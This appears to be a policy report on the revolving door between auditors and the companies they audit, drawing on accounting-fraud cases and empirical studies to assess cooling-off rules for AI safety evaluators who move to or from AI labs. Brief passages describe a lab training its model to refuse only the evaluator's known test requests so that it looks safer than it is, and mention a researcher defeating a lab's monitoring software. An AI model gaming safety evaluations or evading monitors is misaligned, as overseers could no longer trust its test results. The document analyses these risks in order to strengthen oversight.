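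## What happens when auditors leave to join the companies they audited?

Someone who leaves OpenAI to test models for an evaluation organization may return a few years later, or join Anthropic, probably for more money. Former colleagues are then on opposite sides of an audit. An auditor who has never worked at a lab can also leave to join one, and may start thinking about it long before resigning.

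Accountants have been leaving their firms to join clients for decades. *The Auditor to Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2002) describes a 1978 survey of 258 audit professionals who had left their firms within a single year. Of these, 53 had joined a client, and 42 of the 53 had worked on that client's audit. Researchers have studied this move more than they have studied inspectors who come from industry. But their research covers financial accounts, where errors often become clear later, whereas a safety audit may never be checked in this way.

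### Three ways the move can harm an audit

In 2000 the Independence Standards Board, which then wrote independence rules for US auditors, listed three dangers of auditors joining companies they have audited. An auditor who wants to work for a client may do it favours before leaving. The colleagues who stay may trust their former colleague too much. The client also gains an employee who knows the audit plan and can work around it.

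Auditors who do a client favours before leaving to join it are hard to catch, because the rest of the audit team may not know about the job talks. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a manager at PricewaterhouseCoopers who sought the job of chief financial officer at MicroStrategy, a software company, while still auditing it. Ethics rules forbade this, but they worked only if somebody reported the talks. In an experiment by Kaplan and Whitecotton (2001), auditors were generally unlikely to report a manager who kept working on an audit while considering an offer from the client.

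Auditors may place too much trust in a former colleague who has joined the client. In Favere-Marchesi and Emby's goodwill case, auditors sided more often with a finance chief who had been their colleague. An older experiment suggests that the harm can extend beyond a single judgment. Parlin and Bartlett (1994) found that auditors set a higher materiality threshold when the client's controller had managed the previous year's audit. Materiality is the size an error must reach before it counts as important, so a higher threshold generally means less checking throughout the audit.

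A client that knows the audit plan can exploit it even if the remaining auditors are completely independent. *That's What Friends Are For* (Bird, Ho and colleagues, 2015) mentions Phar-Mor, a drugstore chain whose senior managers had worked for its auditor, Coopers & Lybrand. The managers were able to hide a fraud because they knew what the auditors would look for. An evaluator who joins a lab might similarly know which test tasks their former employer keeps secret, how many attempts it gives a model, and which logs it never asks to see.

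The board's remedies covered all three dangers. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *ISB Issues Employment Standard* (2000), auditors had to tell their firm about job talks with a client and leave that client's audit immediately. The firm then had to review their earlier work, consider changing its audit plan, and make sure the remaining team could stand up to their former colleague. If that person had joined the client within a year of leaving the firm and dealt with the audit team there, an auditor from elsewhere in the firm reviewed the next annual audit. An AI evaluator could copy most of these steps with little effort. Changing the plan would take more work, since it could mean writing hundreds of new test tasks.

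### Waste Management

Arthur Andersen audited Waste Management, the world's largest waste-services company, from before its stock market listing in 1971. From then until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer at the company was a former Andersen auditor, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001). About 14 former Andersen employees worked at Waste Management during the 1990s.

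Thomas Hau, an Andersen partner for 30 years, had the closest tie. He led the firm's audit of the company from 1976 to 1983, and Andersen planned to have him lead it again in 1990. Instead, the SEC alleged in a lawsuit, the company's founder invited him to join, and he became its chief accounting officer. His former firm was then auditing his accounts.

The company reported profits it had not earned, partly by assuming that its garbage trucks would last longer and resell for more than it had reason to expect. In 1998 it admitted overstating its pre-tax earnings by about $1.7 billion. Shareholders lost more than $6 billion as the news came out, according to the SEC's *Waste Management Founder and Five Other Former Top Officers Sued* (2002).

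Andersen had found much of this years earlier. By February 1994 its team had identified $128 million of misstatements, enough to cut the company's 1993 net income before special items by 12%. The company refused to correct them. Andersen approved the accounts anyway and drew up a plan for the company to write off the errors, typically over five to seven years. Hau and the chief financial officer, also a former Andersen auditor, signed the plan, but the company failed to keep to it.

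In DeAngelo's terms, the auditors discovered the problem and did not report it. Inside knowledge of Andersen's methods seems to have played a smaller part, although the lawsuit alleges that Hau and two other former Andersen auditors concealed one growing depreciation error from Andersen.

Money could explain Andersen's silence just as well as old friendships could. Waste Management had capped the fee for its audit but let Andersen earn more from other work. Between 1991 and 1997, Andersen billed the company's headquarters about $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other services, and a related consulting firm billed roughly $6 million more. Andersen took these billings into account when it set the lead partner's pay. A firm with no former staff at the client would have had the same financial incentive. Andersen settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings, so no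 trial of the firm tested which explanation was right.

### Enron

Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, also had former Andersen auditors in senior finance posts. One of them, chief accounting officer Richard Causey, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. Andersen kept a whole floor of auditors at Enron year-round, according to the Journal of Accountancy. This arrangement resembles embedded assessment, in which evaluators would work inside a lab. Despite having plenty of access, the auditors approved accounts that were badly misleading.

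Andersen also did Enron's internal auditing, which a company's own employees normally do. Press accounts after the collapse reported that Andersen had hired Enron's internal auditors when it took over the work in the 1990s. If those accounts are right, some people moved from the client to the auditor, as a lab employee does who becomes an AI auditor. Their move would also have created a self-review threat, because Andersen had to decide how far to rely on controls that its new recruits had been checking for Enron.

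Contact between former colleagues can also alert auditors to problems. In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive who had once worked at Andersen, wrote to Enron's chairman about the company's accounting. She also phoned a former colleague at Andersen with the same concerns. An AI evaluator might likewise first hear about a problem from a friend who had moved to the lab, and a ban on all contact between former colleagues would prevent that.

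After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which in effect makes auditors wait a year before taking a senior finance job at a client. But Enron and Waste Management are a poor guide to how often such moves go wrong. People examined these companies' hiring of former auditors because the companies had failed, and there were no hearings about former auditors who kept honest books elsewhere.

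### KPMG and the stolen inspection plans

KPMG's misconduct involved inspectors who left the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, to join a firm they had been inspecting. In 2014 the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of the KPMG audits it had inspected. Three KPMG partners set out to improve the results, partly by recruiting PCAOB employees who could help them get confidential information, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019).

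The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* alleges that a PCAOB supervisor downloaded inspection material while preparing to leave for KPMG. A PCAOB inspector who was looking for a job at KPMG then allegedly sent the supervisor more, including information about a planned inspection. After KPMG hired her, a third PCAOB employee allegedly leaked further information. The SEC confirmed that KPMG obtained lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and the criteria it used to choose them. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's order and paid a $50 million penalty, according to BTW Media.

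The scheme therefore combined a favour before leaving with a leaked audit plan. The leak was valuable because regulators inspect only a sample. Suppose a firm carries out 100 audits, 46 of them faulty, and inspectors pick 50 at random. They should find about 23 faulty audits, or 46%. If the firm gets the list and repairs those 23, the published failure rate will fall from 46% to zero, but the 23 faulty audits outside the sample will remain, so the true rate will fall only to 23%.

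An evaluator testing an AI model might try 200 dangerous requests out of the countless ones that users could make. A lab that knew those 200 could train its model to refuse them, making the model look much safer than it was. This could also happen by accident if the requests ended up in the lab's training data. An evaluator who joins the lab could create this risk without taking any files, because anyone who has spent two years writing test requests will remember many of them.

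### Do companies that hire their auditors publish worse accounts?

Accounting researchers have tried to answer this by comparing large numbers of companies. They can rarely observe manipulation directly, so many of them use discretionary accruals, the part of reported earnings that rests on management's accounting choices. Accruals are the gap between a company's earnings and the cash it received and paid. Some accruals are a normal part of business, such as sales that customers haven't paid for yet. To estimate the normal amount, researchers fit an equation to all the companies in an industry. A common version for short-term accruals is:

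accruals = *a* + *b* × (change in revenue − change in unpaid customer bills) + discretionary accruals

They divide every term by the company's total assets a year earlier, so that large and small companies are comparable. They treat the difference between actual and predicted accruals as discretionary. If a company with $100 million of assets has accruals of $8 million when the equation predicts $3 million, its discretionary accruals are $5 million, or 5% of assets.

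Researchers then either keep the sign or ignore it. Suppose a second company's discretionary accruals are −5%. The signed average for the two companies is zero, while the absolute average is 5%. Signed accruals are better for detecting companies that inflate their profits, while absolute accruals also detect those that hide profits in good years to use later.

*Former audit partners and abnormal accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) provides the clearest sign of harm. It studied companies' accounts for 1998 and 1999. Companies that had a former partner of their current auditor as an officer or director had larger discretionary accruals on both measures, even when compared with companies that had performed similarly. An unusually large number of them just met analysts' profit forecasts, and unusually few just missed. Small manipulations of the accounts to turn narrow misses into successes would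 produce this pattern.

Auditors also seem to give more favourable opinions to companies with such ties. Lennox (2005), in *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, found that companies were more likely to get a clean opinion, one without a warning, if an executive had worked for the audit firm. In about 71% of these cases, the auditor had moved to the client. In the rest, the company had hired an executive's former firm as its auditor, and the result was similar. The auditors could have been lenient, or former auditors might choose to work for healthier companies.

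Other studies found weaker effects. According to Bird and colleagues' summary, Dowdell and Krishnan (2004) found that companies that hired finance executives from their auditor had higher signed accruals than other companies but did not differ in absolute accruals.

Geiger, North and O'Connell reached opposite conclusions in two versions of the same project. Their 2002 draft, which Geiger sent to the SEC in support of restrictions, covered 116 finance executives whom companies had hired straight from their own auditor between 1989 and 1999. In the year of the hire, these companies had higher absolute discretionary accruals than 73 that hired from a different audit firm and, on most measures, than 116 similar companies that hired from outside auditing. The published version, *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (2005), compared changes in accruals and added a group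 of companies that had kept their existing executives. Accruals rose no more at companies that had hired from their own auditor than at the others, either just before or just after the hire.

The change of method may explain the reversal. A company whose accruals are always erratic will look suspicious in the year it hires an auditor, but comparing that year with the company's earlier years may show that nothing changed. The published result is therefore better evidence of the effect of hiring the auditor.

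The early study with the largest sample also has the most favourable findings about these hires. Geiger, Lennox and North studied 3,176 appointments of finance and accounting officers from January 1985 to July 2002. Only 193 of the officers came directly from the company's auditor, according to HKUST (2011), the university where Lennox worked. Share prices rose by an average of 1.2% around those 193 appointments, compared with 0.2% for the whole sample, and the companies' discretionary accruals were no higher afterwards. The SEC later took enforcement action over misleading accounts against 0.5% of the companies that had hired from their auditor and 3.1% of the others.

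The 0.5% enforcement rate represents one company out of 193, compared with the six expected at the other companies' rate. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so it probably reflects a real difference, though not necessarily that former auditors keep better books. Enforcement actions count only detected misconduct, and a former auditor may know how to avoid detection. The rise in share prices is also ambiguous, because shareholders might welcome either a skilled accountant or one who could get difficult numbers past the auditor.

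Investors may like the appointment and still trust the accounts less. Other research that Bird and colleagues discuss found that share prices responded less to a company's earnings announcements after it hired an executive from its auditor, even though the quality of the earnings didn't seem to have changed. If the same happened in AI, a lab that hired its evaluator's staff would benefit less from a favourable report, even if the evaluator's reports were as accurate as before.

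### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies looked at different people. Menon and Williams looked at former partners, including directors and people who had left the audit firm long before. Geiger and colleagues looked at managers and partners who joined the client within a year. As Bird and colleagues point out, studies that include older ties tend to find harm, while those limited to recent moves tend not to. This is odd if ties weaken with time. Perhaps former partners command more respect than former managers, or audit firms watch a colleague who has just left more closely than one who left ten years ago. Recent moves may also be too rare to study well.

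The samples are small. In one test by Geiger and North (2006), only 18 executives had come from the company's auditor. If hiring an auditor raised the risk of enforcement action from 3% to 6%, a study would need roughly 750 companies that had hired their auditor, and as many that hadn't, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. None of the early studies of recent hires had a sample near that size.

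Discretionary accruals are also a crude measure. They include everything the equation fails to predict, so a company with an unusual business can look like a manipulator. When a new finance chief corrects a predecessor's mistakes, the accounts change sharply in the first year, which can look like manipulation in absolute accruals. But a clever fraud may leave accruals looking normal.

Companies also hire people from their audit firm for reasons that affect their accounts. Those that did so before Sarbanes-Oxley tended to be younger, more profitable and faster growing than those that hired elsewhere. Growth makes accruals harder to predict, which could make the hires look harmful when they were not. Auditors also know which clients have good accounts and may prefer to work for those, which would make the hires look less harmful than they were.

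Bird and colleagues tested the second possibility using the careers of more than 63,000 former audit-firm employees who held accounting jobs below executive level at large and medium-sized US companies from 2009 to 2013. Companies where a larger share of these employees came from the current auditor were less likely to have a serious misstatement in their accounts. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with a fall of 5.5 percentage points in the risk of a misstatement, from an average of 16.7%. When a company changed audit firms, the pattern disappeared for former staff of the old auditor, and a weaker version appeared for former staff of the new one. If good companies had simply attracted their own auditors, the pattern should have survived the change. Few companies changed auditors, however, so the test is only suggestive.

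The benefit came mainly from junior employees. They know what the auditors need and can prepare it properly, but have little power to distort the accounts and less to gain from doing so. An evaluator should probably worry more about a former director who decides which logs it may see than about a former engineer who prepares them.

### When the former auditor's job is to oversee

Former auditors seem to do more good when their new job is to check the company's managers. An audit committee is the group of board members who hire and supervise a company's auditor. In *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee*, Christensen, Omer and colleagues (2019) studied clients of the four largest audit firms from 2004 to 2012. Companies with a former partner of their auditor on the committee were less likely to have to correct their accounts later or to be late in reporting a serious weakness in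 their controls. They also paid 3% less for their audits.

These companies were less likely to dismiss the committee member's old firm. Loyalty could explain this, but so could satisfaction with a good audit. Christensen and colleagues found no sign that any favouritism had reduced audit quality. Most of these members had left their firm at least a year earlier, because the law required it by then.

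Naiker and Sharma (2009) found that companies with a former audit partner on the audit committee reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls. It made little difference whether the partner came from the company's own auditor or another firm, so the benefit probably came from knowing how to audit rather than from knowing the auditors. Further tests gave no sign that these companies were hiding weaknesses.

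A former evaluator who joins a lab's board or an internal team that challenges its safety claims may therefore be useful to later auditors. Waste Management's former auditors prepared the accounts and negotiated with Andersen over them. The equivalent at a lab would be someone who writes its risk reports and answers the evaluator's questions about them.

### Does hoping for a job make an auditor lenient?

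None of the studies of company accounts can easily detect favours that auditors did for their future employers before leaving. Geiger and colleagues found nothing unusual in the year before the hire in either version of their study, but accruals wouldn't show that an auditor had merely declined to ask a hard question. Such favours are easier to detect in research on lawyers and credit-rating analysts, because their work leaves a record of individual decisions.

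Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts from 1990 to 2007. A lawyer hoping to join a private firm could go easy on the firm's clients or try to impress the firm by winning. On average the evidence favoured the second explanation, as outcomes tended to be tougher when the lawyers later left for firms that defend companies against the SEC. There was evidence of leniency in some subsets of cases.

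Credit-rating analysts judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, 2016) compared the ratings of analysts who went to work for a company they had rated with another agency's ratings of the same companies. Before moving, the analysts became more generous to their future employer, but not to the other companies they rated. *The Job Rating Game* (Elisabeth Kempf, 2020) studied analysts who rated bundles of loans and found that those who moved to investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues. Accuracy also improved when such jobs became easier to get.

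| People studied | Possible new employer | Was that employer under review? | Behaviour before the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC lawyers | Law firms | No, but its clients were | Tougher on average |
| Corporate credit analysts | Companies they rated | Yes | More generous to that company |
| Analysts of bundled loans | Investment banks | Often indirectly, as the seller | More accurate |

The results fit together if people try to give a future employer what it wants. A law firm wants a skilled litigator, and an investment bank may want someone who can value complicated debt correctly. A company that needs a good credit rating benefits directly from a generous one. Lucca and colleagues found that more bank regulators left for the industry when enforcement was intense, which is closer to the result for SEC lawyers.

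AI evaluators are most like the corporate credit analysts, because the labs they review are also among their most likely future employers. With so few labs, even an evaluator with no particular job in mind has reason to stay on good terms with all of them. But labs also value people who can find flaws in their models. The METR researcher who spent weeks defeating Anthropic's monitoring software was, intentionally or not, demonstrating skills that a lab's security team would want.

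An evaluator who hopes to work for a lab can also show skill by finding a serious flaw and explaining it to the lab's engineers, then save the lab embarrassment by describing the flaw mildly in the published report. The hope of a job could therefore make evaluators more likely to find problems but less likely to report them publicly. SEC lawyers have less opportunity to impress prospective employers while playing down problems, because they show their skill in public lawsuits.

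The prospect of a job at a lab can give an auditor as large an incentive as owning its shares. Suppose the job would be worth $500,000 more than staying at the evaluator, and softening one finding would raise the chance of an offer from 20% to 25%. The auditor's expected gain would be $25,000, the same amount that someone with $500,000 of the lab's stock would lose if its value fell by 5%. If the lab preferred tough evaluators and softening the finding lowered the chance of an offer by five percentage points, the auditor would have a $25,000 incentive to be strict. Auditors can sell their shares before an audit, but they can't be made to stop wanting a better-paid job.

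Researchers could detect this kind of leniency in AI audits if two teams tested the same models independently. They could check whether an evaluator who later joined a lab had been milder than the other team about that lab but not about its competitors, the pattern the Cornaggias and Xia found among credit analysts. For now, few audits overlap enough for this comparison, and so few evaluators have moved to labs that one unusual person could determine the result.

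## Do cooling-off periods work?

Regulators usually require a cooling-off period when people move between auditors and their clients. The wait gives friendships time to weaken and the audit plan time to go out of date. It can also make a client's job offer less tempting to an auditor who is still checking its accounts. Most financial rules set the period at about a year. Some evidence suggests that cooling-off periods change behaviour, and rather more suggests that they deter people from the work, but there is very little evidence on how long they should last.

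### What the financial rules require

The main US rules are section 206 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* and the SEC's Rule 2-01 (2021). Article 22a of the European Union's *Directive 2006/43/EC* (2006) sets a waiting period for audit partners. The accountants' international code, which ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) reprints, covers moves in both directions between audit firms and their clients. Internal auditors follow the Global Internal Audit Standards.

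| Move | Rule | Who it covers | How long | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor to client | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 206 | Anyone who took part in the audit | One year | Becoming chief executive or a top finance officer |
| Auditor to client | SEC Rule 2-01 | Most of the audit team | One year | Any role overseeing financial reporting |
| Auditor to client | European Union, Article 22a | Key audit partners | One year, or two at public-interest entities | Senior management and board posts |
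| Auditor to client | International code, section 524 | Key audit partners of public-interest entities | Until the client issues 12 months of accounts they did not help to audit | Director, officer and senior finance posts |
| Client to auditor | SEC Rule 2-01 | All of the client's former staff | No fixed wait | Auditing any period when they worked there |
| Client to auditor | International code, section 522 | Former directors, officers and staff with significant influence over the accounts | No fixed wait | Auditing any period when they held the post |
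| Within a company | Internal auditors' standards | Internal auditors | One year | Checking an activity they were responsible for |

Key audit partners lead an audit or make its main judgments. Public-interest entities include listed companies and banks.

Section 206 restricts the accounting firm, not the person who moves. A company can hire anyone from its audit team immediately if it is willing to change auditors. The EU rule restricts the individual auditor, and the EU's Court of Justice has read it strictly. In March 2021 the court ruled that a person takes up a post when they agree the contract, not when they start work, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *European Union* (2021). A partner therefore can't sign with a client straight away and count the months before the start date as the cooling-off period.

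The SEC's one-year cooling-off period can last much longer than a year. The SEC counts back from the start of the audit for the year in which the company hires the person, and it treats each audit as starting the day after the company files its previous annual report. Suppose a company reports by calendar year and files every 1 March, and an auditor stops working on its accounts at the end of June 2025. The audit of the 2026 accounts begins on 2 March 2026, less than a year after she stopped. If the company makes her finance chief at any time in 2026, her old firm loses its independence, so she has to wait at least 18 months.

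The SEC also exempts staff who spent ten hours or less on the audit from the waiting period, unless they were one of its two senior partners. The audit committee can approve a hire without the wait in an emergency.

### Rules for people who join the auditor

An accounting firm may hire a client's former employee of any rank at any time. But a lesser-known part of the SEC rule bars the recruit from taking part in, or being in a position to influence, the audit of any period when they worked for the client. Someone who left in March can't work on the audit of that year's accounts but can work on the next year's.

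The international code leaves more to judgment. It bars influential former staff from the audit of any period in which they held their post. For later periods, ACCA's text says firms should consider the person's old position, the time since they left and their role on the audit team. Independence may be threatened if the audit has to evaluate the recruit's past decisions or work, but an independent review of the recruit's audit work may be enough to deal with this. The code has a parallel section for other kinds of assurance, such as reports on internal controls or legal compliance, which are closer to a safety audit.

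Under the internal auditors' standards, auditors may not assess specific activities they used to be responsible for, and an auditor is presumed to lack objectivity if that responsibility ended less than 12 months ago. The rule covers only those activities, so a former payroll manager can audit purchasing on her first day.

These rules restrict what new hires can work on but still allow the hiring, which makes them easier to copy in a field short of recruits. But AI systems don't divide neatly into years as accounts do. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example, who designed a lab's tests for dangerous biological knowledge, left in March 2026 and joined an evaluator in April. A rule based on periods would keep her off an audit of the lab's risk report for January to June but let her work on the one for July to December. If the lab still used her tests in the autumn, she would be judging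 her own work. The code's warning about past decisions would still apply in that case.

### Do waits make the overseers' work better?

Studies from before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can't easily be compared to judge its cooling-off period, because they cover different groups of people. Research on finance chiefs who came straight from the auditor mostly covers hires made before the Act, which discouraged such hires. Later studies cover junior staff, who are exempt from the cooling-off period, or audit committee members, most of whom had left their audit firm long enough before to satisfy it. The Act also created a new audit regulator and required independent audit committees, so nobody can attribute better accounts after 2002 to the cooling-off period alone.

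The early results leave little for a cooling-off period to improve. According to HKUST's summary of the largest study, the restriction may have been unnecessary because such appointments were uncommon and did no clear harm. Averages can hide a few serious failures, so a cooling-off period might still be worth having to guard against another case like Waste Management. But a one-year rule might not have prevented that case. Thomas Hau had stopped leading the company's audit about seven years before it hired him, so the rule would have applied only if he had worked on the audit in some other role since.

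Studies of government officials offer better tests, because different people came under the rules at different times. US law bars senior federal officials from contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf for a year after they leave, but they can still take a job in the industry and advise behind the scenes. The ban covers only officials whose basic pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) examined federal payroll records in *Closing the Revolving Door* and found unusually many officials paid just below the threshold. They estimate that in the agencies where this happened, 49% of regulators held their pay down to avoid the ban, giving up about $6,400 each.

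The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the pay threshold only after that. Once the ban applied, SEC lawyers paid above the threshold took more enforcement action. Kalmenovitz and colleagues infer that hopes of an industry job had been making them lenient. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that SEC lawyers who left for defence firms had won tougher outcomes on average. Both findings could be right if lawyers who wanted to move brought fewer cases but fought them harder.

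Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, found a weaker effect in electricity regulation. They compared US states that restricted officials' later jobs with states that didn't, from 1960 to 1996. If commissioners are generous to utilities because they want to work for them, the laws should lower electricity prices. Industrial prices fell by roughly 5 to 9% in the first four years, but the effect then disappeared. Prices for households and commercial customers showed no clear change.

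Even the temporary fall may be smaller than it looks. Industrial prices were already an estimated 4% lower in the year before a law passed, although this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Law and Long suggest that the fall didn't last because the utilities eventually had to pass rising costs on to customers, or because they found other ways to influence commissioners. If the second explanation is right, a lab that could no longer offer evaluators jobs might rely more on its control over access.

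Prices are also an indirect measure of how well regulators do their work. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Brancaccio and Kang that used a more direct one, the complexity of municipal bonds. The study found that bonds became simpler in states that restricted the later jobs of officials who help to issue them. This fits the idea that the banks selling the bonds had lost some influence over their design.

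All of these rules apply to people leaving the overseer. They are useful evidence about evaluators who might join a lab, but not about whether waiting makes a former lab employee a better auditor.

### How long should the wait be?

The most direct test of how the length of a cooling-off period matters concerns audit partners who hand over a client after several years and later return. Mattocks, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Length of the Cooling-Off Period Affect Audit Quality?*, studied how long these partners stayed away, ahead of an increase in Australia's minimum break. Longer breaks were associated with worse audits while the partner was away and only marginally better ones after the partner returned.

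These partners never worked for the client, but like former insiders, they return to people and systems they know after time apart. The study also found that the length of the break depended on factors such as how busy the partner was and how important the client was. Those factors could also affect the audit, so the small benefit may not come from the break itself.

Other evidence on length is less direct. A 2020 study by Strickland, also summarized by Fisman and colleagues, found that interest groups hired fewer former legislators as lobbyists in states with longer waits. That suggests connections or knowledge lose value over time, but not that legislators behaved better in office. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model to estimate that doubling the federal wait to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%. Abolishing the wait would increase leniency by 1.7%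 and recruitment by 0.2%. The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the ban by keeping their pay down, which wouldn't work if the rule covered everyone.

None of this explains why the cooling-off period for a partner who audits a listed company should be two years in the EU and about one in the US. Lawmakers seem to have made reasonable guesses and kept them.

### Effects on public trust

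Public trust may be a better reason for a cooling-off period than audit quality. Investors seemed to trust a company's earnings less after it hired someone from its auditor, so a rule that reassured them would have been useful even if it didn't improve audits.

*An examination of perceptions of auditor independence and financial reporting quality* (2010) points out that the one-year wait may make auditors look more independent but also stop companies from hiring the candidates who know their accounts best. Daugherty and Dickins (2008), in *The Value of 'Cooling Off'*, ask whether investors want the same one-year wait for everyone, regardless of rank or involvement, or would do as well with disclosure by each company. Disclosure would keep more candidates available, but readers would have to know how much to discount a report, and the jar-of-coins experiment suggests that they discount too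 little.

A year may also be too short to satisfy outsiders. Investors in European banks still seemed to care about industry jobs from the past five years. If readers of AI audits think the same way, they will see little difference between someone who left a lab 13 months ago and someone who left last week. One advantage of a waiting period over a promise to be objective is that anyone who knows the dates can check it.

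### Effects on the supply of recruits

By December 2025, 40 US states had restricted what officials could do after leaving office. Fisman and colleagues used the laws' different starting dates to study who ran for state legislatures between 1968 and 2022. The laws reduced the job moves they targeted, and the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving fell by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%.

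But fewer people ran for office. The average number of new candidates fell by 0.14 from 0.92, or about 15%, and the chance that a candidate stood unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points from 31%. Independents and moderates were the most likely to stay away. Fisman and colleagues reason that people with strong political convictions would run anyway, while others give more weight to what they could earn afterwards. An evaluator that barred its staff from joining labs for a year after leaving might keep its most committed applicants but lose some who saw the job as one good option among several, which could narrow the range of views on its staff.

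The effect on the quality of recruits is less clear. In *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, Law and Long (2011) found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise and served shorter terms. Their 2012 paper, which covers 97 commissioners, estimates that those barred by law from working on their old cases served about three years less. The legislators, by contrast, stayed longer. Fisman and colleagues got mixed results on candidates' education and mention an Italian study in which restrictions led to better-educated politicians.

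A waiting period before starting audit work would affect recruits even more directly. If it covered every lab, researchers leaving OpenAI would have to spend a year on other work, and many would never move into auditing. Accountants avoid this problem because their restrictions apply client by client. Under a similar rule, a former OpenAI researcher could audit Anthropic while waiting to audit OpenAI.

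### When waiting makes an auditor worse

Waiting also uses up the knowledge that made the recruit worth hiring. If knowledge or attachment halves every *h* months, the share left after *t* months is:

share left = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

Suppose a former insider's useful knowledge of the lab halves every 9 months and their attachment to it halves every 24. After a 12-month wait, about 40% of the knowledge (0.5^(12 ÷ 9)) and 71% of the attachment (0.5^(12 ÷ 24)) remain, so the wait has reduced the insider's expertise more than their bias. If the two half-lives are swapped, 71% of the knowledge and 40% of the attachment remain, and the wait has achieved its purpose.

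The invented auditors from the start of the report show what this does to an audit. The former insider began with a 30-point advantage over the outsider in finding problems and a 25-point disadvantage in reporting them. If the advantage shrinks with knowledge and the disadvantage with attachment, the insider exposes these shares of the lab's problems:

| Months waited | Knowledge halves every 9 months, attachment every 24 | Knowledge halves every 24 months, attachment every 9 |
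|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 56% |
| 6 | 51% | 60% |
| 12 | 48% | 61% |
| 24 | 45% | 59% |
| 36 | 45% | 57% |

The outsider exposes 47.5% throughout. When knowledge fades faster than attachment, waiting makes the insider worse from the first month, and after about 13 months the outsider is the better choice. When attachment fades faster than knowledge, the insider improves for about a year and then slowly gets worse. With these starting figures, a short wait helps only if the half-life of knowledge is at least 5% longer than that of attachment.

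Nobody has measured how quickly former lab staff lose their expertise or their connections. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left within the past two years, which it interprets as a sign that the regulators brought useful knowledge. According to Fisman and colleagues, most other researchers think former officials are valuable mainly for their connections. If so, the fading that Strickland found would be evidence about connections rather than expertise.

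The first column of results is probably closer to the truth for specific knowledge from a frontier lab, much of which can go out of date before old friendships fade. General skill lasts longer, but a recruit could use it to audit a competitor's models during the cooling-off period, so it is a poor reason to let them audit their old employer sooner.

### Which ties fade and which don't

Friendships usually weaken when people stop working together, but the time since someone left is only a rough guide to how much. According to ACCA's text of the code, the danger from a close relationship with a senior manager falls when that manager leaves the client. A former insider whose whole team has since quit may have few friends left at the lab after six months, while someone who still shares a house or a research centre with old colleagues may be as close to them three years after leaving the lab as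 on the last day there.

A former employee's responsibility for a system ends when the lab stops using it. A one-year cooling-off period could be more than enough for someone who built a monitoring tool that the lab rewrites every few months, and far too short for someone who wrote a safety framework that stays in force for five years. Whether the lab still uses the recruit's work would be a better test than the number of months since they left, although someone other than the recruit should check.

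A former employee who keeps $2 million of a lab's stock has the same financial incentive to favor the lab after a year's cooling-off period, and a larger one if the price has risen. The SEC's ban on direct investments in a client therefore applies no matter how long ago the auditor bought the shares. Someone who inherits such shares or receives them as an unexpected gift has to dispose of them within 30 days of being able to. Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can also outlast any cooling-off period.

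Shared assumptions may be the problem that cooling-off periods are least able to fix, because time away from a lab doesn't show people that its methods were wrong. A researcher who learned at a lab that 200 clean test runs are enough will probably still think so after a year away. Working for a few weeks with colleagues who ask where that number came from might do more to change the researcher's mind.

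## Which rules now cover former lab staff who audit AI companies?

Among current rules for AI auditors, only the US federal ethics rules appear to set a fixed waiting period for recruits from a lab, and they cover only government employees. Private evaluators write their own policies. METR has published a summary of its policy. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published four clauses of its policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people make biological weapons, has described how it applies a standard it shares with other evaluators. Illinois has an audit law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the EU has its Code of Practice. New York City has required independent audits of hiring software since 2023.

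The table shows whether each rule would let an auditor have a researcher lead an audit of the lab she left last month.

| Rule | If she has sold her shares | If she still owns some |
|---|---|---|
| METR's summary | Yes | Yes, if METR discloses a conflict it can't remove |
| Apollo Research's four clauses | Yes | No |
| SecureBio's account of its practices | Yes, with disclosure of any relevant conflict | The same |
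| US federal ethics rules | Not for a year, unless her agency authorises it | Usually not |
| UK civil service rules | Her department decides | Not if her decisions could affect the shares' value |
| Illinois audit law | Yes, with disclosure of any conflict | Unclear |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Depends on the meaning of "independent" | The same |
| New York City's hiring-software rule | Yes, unless she worked on the software | No |

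A "yes" means only that the published wording doesn't forbid it. METR and SecureBio have fuller policies, and Apollo describes its clauses as some of the details of an internal policy, so all three may be stricter in practice.

### What private evaluators promise

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Such disclosures are more useful when they are specific. The one Gyges quotes, that some METR staff have strong social ties to lab employees, doesn't identify the staff or the labs. A reader of a safety report review would want to know whether the lead reviewer used to work for the lab that wrote the report.

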